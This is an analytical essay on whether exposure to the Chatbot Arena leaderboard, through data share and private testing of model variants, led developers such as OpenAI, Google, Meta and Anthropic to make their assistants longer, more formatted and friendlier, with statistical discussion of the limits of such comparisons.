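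The result can also depend on whether the change in length is measured in words or as a percentage. If one group's answers go from 400 words to 600 and the other's from 200 to 300, the estimated effect is 100 words. In percentage terms, both grew by half, so the estimated effect is zero.

### Measures of exposure

Singh and colleagues' audit of Arena provides the best available measures of developers' exposure. They estimated each developer's share of the site's data from the number of battles its models played, using leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 in which they asked the anonymous models who they were. The last column below gives the highest share of a single day's battles that any one of the developer's models appeared in.

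| Developer | Share of Arena data | Private variants found | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% | 3 | 34.0% |
| Google | 19.2% | 10 | 34.2% |
| Meta | 23.2% together with Anthropic | 43 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | 23.2% together with Meta | 0 | 16.2% |
| xAI | Not reported | 1 | 22.0% |
| Amazon | Not reported | 7 | 16.4% |

Meta's 43 variants include 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images.

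These measures rank the developers differently. OpenAI had the largest share of data of any developer named in the audit, but few private variants. Anthropic had no known private variants, but its Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in 29 of the 179 battles that the researchers collected on 25 February 2025. An analyst could reasonably put Anthropic in a less exposed group, but not in a group with no exposure.

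A developer's large share of the data can also result from its assistant's style rather than cause it. Arena shows new models and those in its top ten more often, so an assistant that ranks highly because voters like its formatting will collect more votes. A developer whose model appears in many battles also may not receive all the data from them. Developers that serve their own models to Arena see every prompt sent to those models, but a developer whose model runs on another company's servers may have to request a 20% sample. Developers also don't have to train on the data they receive.

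Private testing is closer to a deliberate effort to learn what voters like. It also brings in data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. But the counts of privately tested models cover only three months, which included the run-up to Llama 4. They also depend on models naming their maker correctly. One of Amazon's models usually didn't identify itself, and some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't identify another 14 models, more than they attributed to Google.

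Google and OpenAI may have tested several variants earlier too. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think a developer could hardly top the ranking twice in a week without testing variants in parallel. This is plausible, but they have no counts of variants for that period.

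Public statements are another possible measure of exposure. Meta advertised its Arena score when it released Llama 4, and Caoui cites announcements from Google and xAI as examples of the leaderboard's use in marketing. However, companies mostly advertise good results, so this measure partly reflects who ranked well, and a developer that tried hard for a high rank and failed would look unexposed.

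Most of the evidence for all three measures comes from 2024 and 2025, after assistants' style had begun to change. A good comparison would classify developers by their exposure before that change.

### Arena's reply

Arena responded that it would make explicit in its policy that every developer may test several variants before release. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying it tries to meet all testing requests within its capacity. The auditors had found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew they could test privately. Both accounts could be true, since companies with many candidate models have more use for private testing.

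The disagreement over who was offered private testing affects how well a comparison of developers can show causation. If Arena offered it only to some developers, their exposure depended partly on Arena's decisions, which would make the groups more comparable. If any developer could have it, the heavy users were the companies that wanted it most, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

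The two sides also disagree about how much testing many variants helps. Arena said that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. It promised to label a score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. This deals with variants that win by luck. According to the auditors' formula, luck gives a score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, real differences account for

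$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 91\%$$

of the variance in their scores. New votes will remove the lucky part of the winner's lead and leave the rest.

The lasting part of the winning variant's lead matters more for style than the temporary part, because voters may prefer that variant for its longer or friendlier answers. Even if Arena is right that inflated scores soon fall to the right level, private testing could still have changed which style developers released.

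The audit doesn't establish how large the real differences usually are. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap about as large as the combined margin of error. Their simulations are harder to interpret, because a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 from testing 20.

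Arena's first response stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. This disappointed Willison, who thought the response left out the main complaint, that a developer can choose its best-scoring variant and keep the other scores hidden. Arena says several of the audit's claims are wrong. The auditors also have a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and they began the study after one of its models seemed to get too few battles.

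The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" and no longer names Meta. Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented private testing and unequal access to data as main findings in their conference slides.

### How style changed at different developers

Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, compared Arena conversations from two periods in a draft dated December 2025. The average answer had changed a great deal:

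| | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Bold passages | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bullet points | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Headings | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Answers with emoji | 2% | 15% |
| Answers with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |
| Answers with an assertive tone | 42% | 48% |

The optional style-control ranking appeared at the very end of the first period and evidently did not stop the growth. But these averages cover whichever models were on the site at the time, and the prompts had changed too.

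Caoui compared developers by estimating how each model's answers differed from those of a reference group, adjusting for topic and calendar quarter. OpenAI's answers became easier to read, while Anthropic's became more complex. One measure was the SMOG index, which uses the number of words with three or more syllables to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. OpenAI's trend wasn't steady, since the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was already among its more readable models and two early versions of GPT-4 Turbo were the hardest to read.

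A language model labelled the tone of each answer. Assertive wording, such as "You should do X", became more common at OpenAI and Google but stayed fairly stable at Anthropic. A positive tone became more common at OpenAI, Google and Meta but changed little at Anthropic. These trends fit the exposure account if Anthropic was less exposed to the arena than the other developers.

Length and formatting fit less well. Anthropic's answers were shorter than those of its main American rivals, but difference-in-differences compares changes over time, so a lasting gap doesn't count. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, from May 2025, wrote longer answers and used more bold type than any earlier Claude model in the data. Caoui did not test whether answers grew faster at the more exposed developers.

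The rise in assertiveness is also hard to attribute to votes. In Caoui's estimates, Arena's voters like assertive answers slightly less than neutral ones, so a developer had little to gain from making its answers more assertive. Voters also showed no clear average preference for simpler wording. Caoui suggests that the differences in readability may reflect the kinds of users each company wants to attract, which would confound the comparison.

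Of the 103 models, 55 were on the site in the first period and 52 in the second, so only four were there in both. The adjustment for calendar quarter can therefore barely separate the effects of new models from those of new visitors. Comparing developers partly solves this problem, because they all received prompts from the same visitors.

### What users gained

Caoui also estimated how much users benefited from the changes. The calculation compares three sets of models: those available in July 2024, those available in July 2025, and an imaginary set with the capabilities of 2025 but the average style of 2024. On the study's scale of satisfaction, the three sets are worth 4.60, 6.35 and 5.66 to the average user. The share of the gain that comes from intelligence is therefore

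$$\frac{5.66 - 4.60}{6.35 - 4.60} \approx 61\%$$

If users pick the best model for each prompt, intelligence accounts for 61% of the gain and style for the other 39%. Intelligence here means benchmark scores, the ability to reason and the amount of text a model can take in. If users stay with one company, intelligence accounts for 58%. Style accounts for more of the gain in practical advice (44%) than in coding (29%).

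These figures describe what users value. They don't show why developers changed their assistants, because the study doesn't model developers' decisions. The 39% would be the same whether companies had changed style to win votes, to please paying customers or by accident.

The estimates of what users value also come from Arena's voters. If a developer tuned its assistant to please those voters, the calculation would count the change as a gain for users in general, even if nobody else liked it. The calculation also treats all extra length as style, though Caoui acknowledges that longer answers may be more complete.

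### Excess length at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Changes in what users ask don't affect the YapBench scores from Borisov and colleagues, which measure how many characters a response uses beyond a sufficient answer. The margins in the last column are calculated as if the two scores were independent.

| Model line | Earlier version | Later version | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.5: 199.7 | 4.5: 285.0 | +85 ± 46 |
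| Claude Haiku (Anthropic) | 3.5: 401.2 | 4.5: 333.2 | −68 ± 37 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 2.5: 539.8 | 3: 226.0 | −314 ± 117 |
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 2.0: 326.5 | 2.5: 210.5 | −116 ± 121 |
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 2.5: 210.5 | 3: 339.3 | +129 ± 98 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.0: 227.7 | 2.5: 476.2 | +249 ± 120 |
| Llama (Meta) | 3.3 70B: 312.8 | 4 Maverick: 342.8 | +30 ± 79 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 97.0, about half the padding of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but padding rose by over 40% within the Sonnet line. Opus is a larger model than Sonnet, and the test includes no earlier Opus to compare it with.

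Comparing Google with Anthropic gives equally contradictory results, because each developer's answers got longer in one model line and shorter in another. Answers from Gemini Pro, treated as the more exposed line, got 314 characters shorter, while those from Claude Sonnet got 85 characters longer. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −399 characters, which would mean that exposure made answers much shorter. The same comparison between Gemini Flash-Lite (+249) and Claude Haiku (−68) gives +317. Both estimates are larger than their margins of error, so uncertainty from the choice of prompts can't explain the contradiction.

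Exposure also doesn't predict which developers pad most. The audit found one of xAI's models in 22% of a day's battles, but xAI's Grok 4 scored 126.3, below every Anthropic model in the test except Opus 4.5. OpenAI's recent main models also scored well below Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Caoui's data, however, xAI and Google had the longest answers. As with GPT-4o, how wordy a model seems depends on the prompts.

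YapBench neither supports nor refutes the exposure account. All the Anthropic and Google models in the test came out after Arena opened, so there are no pre-Arena scores to compare for either company. The scores also leave out formatting and don't measure tone separately, even though tone is the trait that best fits the exposure account.

### Chosen exposure and imitation

The groups would not be comparable even with a complete set of old and new models, because developers choose much of their exposure to the arena. A company that sells a chat app to the public may want both a high rank and a friendly tone. In that case, $g_{\text{more}}$ would exceed $g_{\text{less}}$ and the estimate would be too high.

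Differences between the companies' customers further confound the comparison. One company may shorten its model's answers because its customers are programmers who pay by the token, while another may make its model warmer because its chat users ask for that. Subtracting each company's starting levels removes the effect of constant differences between customers, but not of differences that grow as each company learns what its users like.

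Imitation has the opposite effect. If less exposed developers pick up a share $s$ of Arena's effect on the others, and trends are otherwise parallel, the estimate shrinks to

$$(1 - s)\, a_{\text{more}}$$

If less exposed developers fully imitated more exposed ones, comparing them would give an estimate of zero even if Arena had changed every assistant. So the longer answers from Claude 4 don't rule out an effect of Arena on length, because Anthropic may have followed its rivals. But we would also expect those longer answers if Arena had never mattered.

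The true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate. Imitation can only lower the estimate, but differences in customers and developers' choice of how much exposure to have can raise it.

### How much six developers can prove

A permutation test asks how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if the "more exposed" labels had no connection to style. With six developers, three of them more exposed, there are

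$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

ways to assign the labels. The analyst computes the gap for each and counts how many are at least as large as the real one.

Suppose average length grew by 60, 50 and 45 words at the three more exposed developers and by 40, 20 and 10 at the other three. Of the 20 ways to label three of the six as more exposed, the real one gives the largest gap, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest this test can give. If the developer at 40 had imitated its rivals and grown by 48 instead, switching its label with that of the developer at 45 would give a larger gap, and the p-value would rise to 2/20, or 0.10. A two-sided test, which also allows for exposure making answers shorter, can't give a p-value below 0.10 even if every more exposed developer grew more than every other developer.

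Testing more prompts would measure each assistant's style more precisely, but there would still be only 20 ways to assign the developers to the more and less exposed groups. Adding developers helps much more. With eight developers, four of them more exposed, there are 70 possible assignments and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014. A small p-value only makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap in style. Because the companies chose their exposure, the gap could still come from differences between their customers.

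The trends in positive tone come from even fewer developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta are in the more exposed group, and only Anthropic is in the less exposed group. Anthropic's assistant changed least, as predicted, but a developer picked at random from the four would have a one in four chance of being the one that changed least.

Even the best possible p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the groups in advance. OpenAI, for example, is among the most exposed developers when exposure is measured by share of arena data, but it ranks behind Meta, Google and Amazon when exposure is measured by private testing. An analyst who tries three measures and reports the most favourable one could get a p-value of 0.05 or lower up to 15% of the time even if exposure has no effect.
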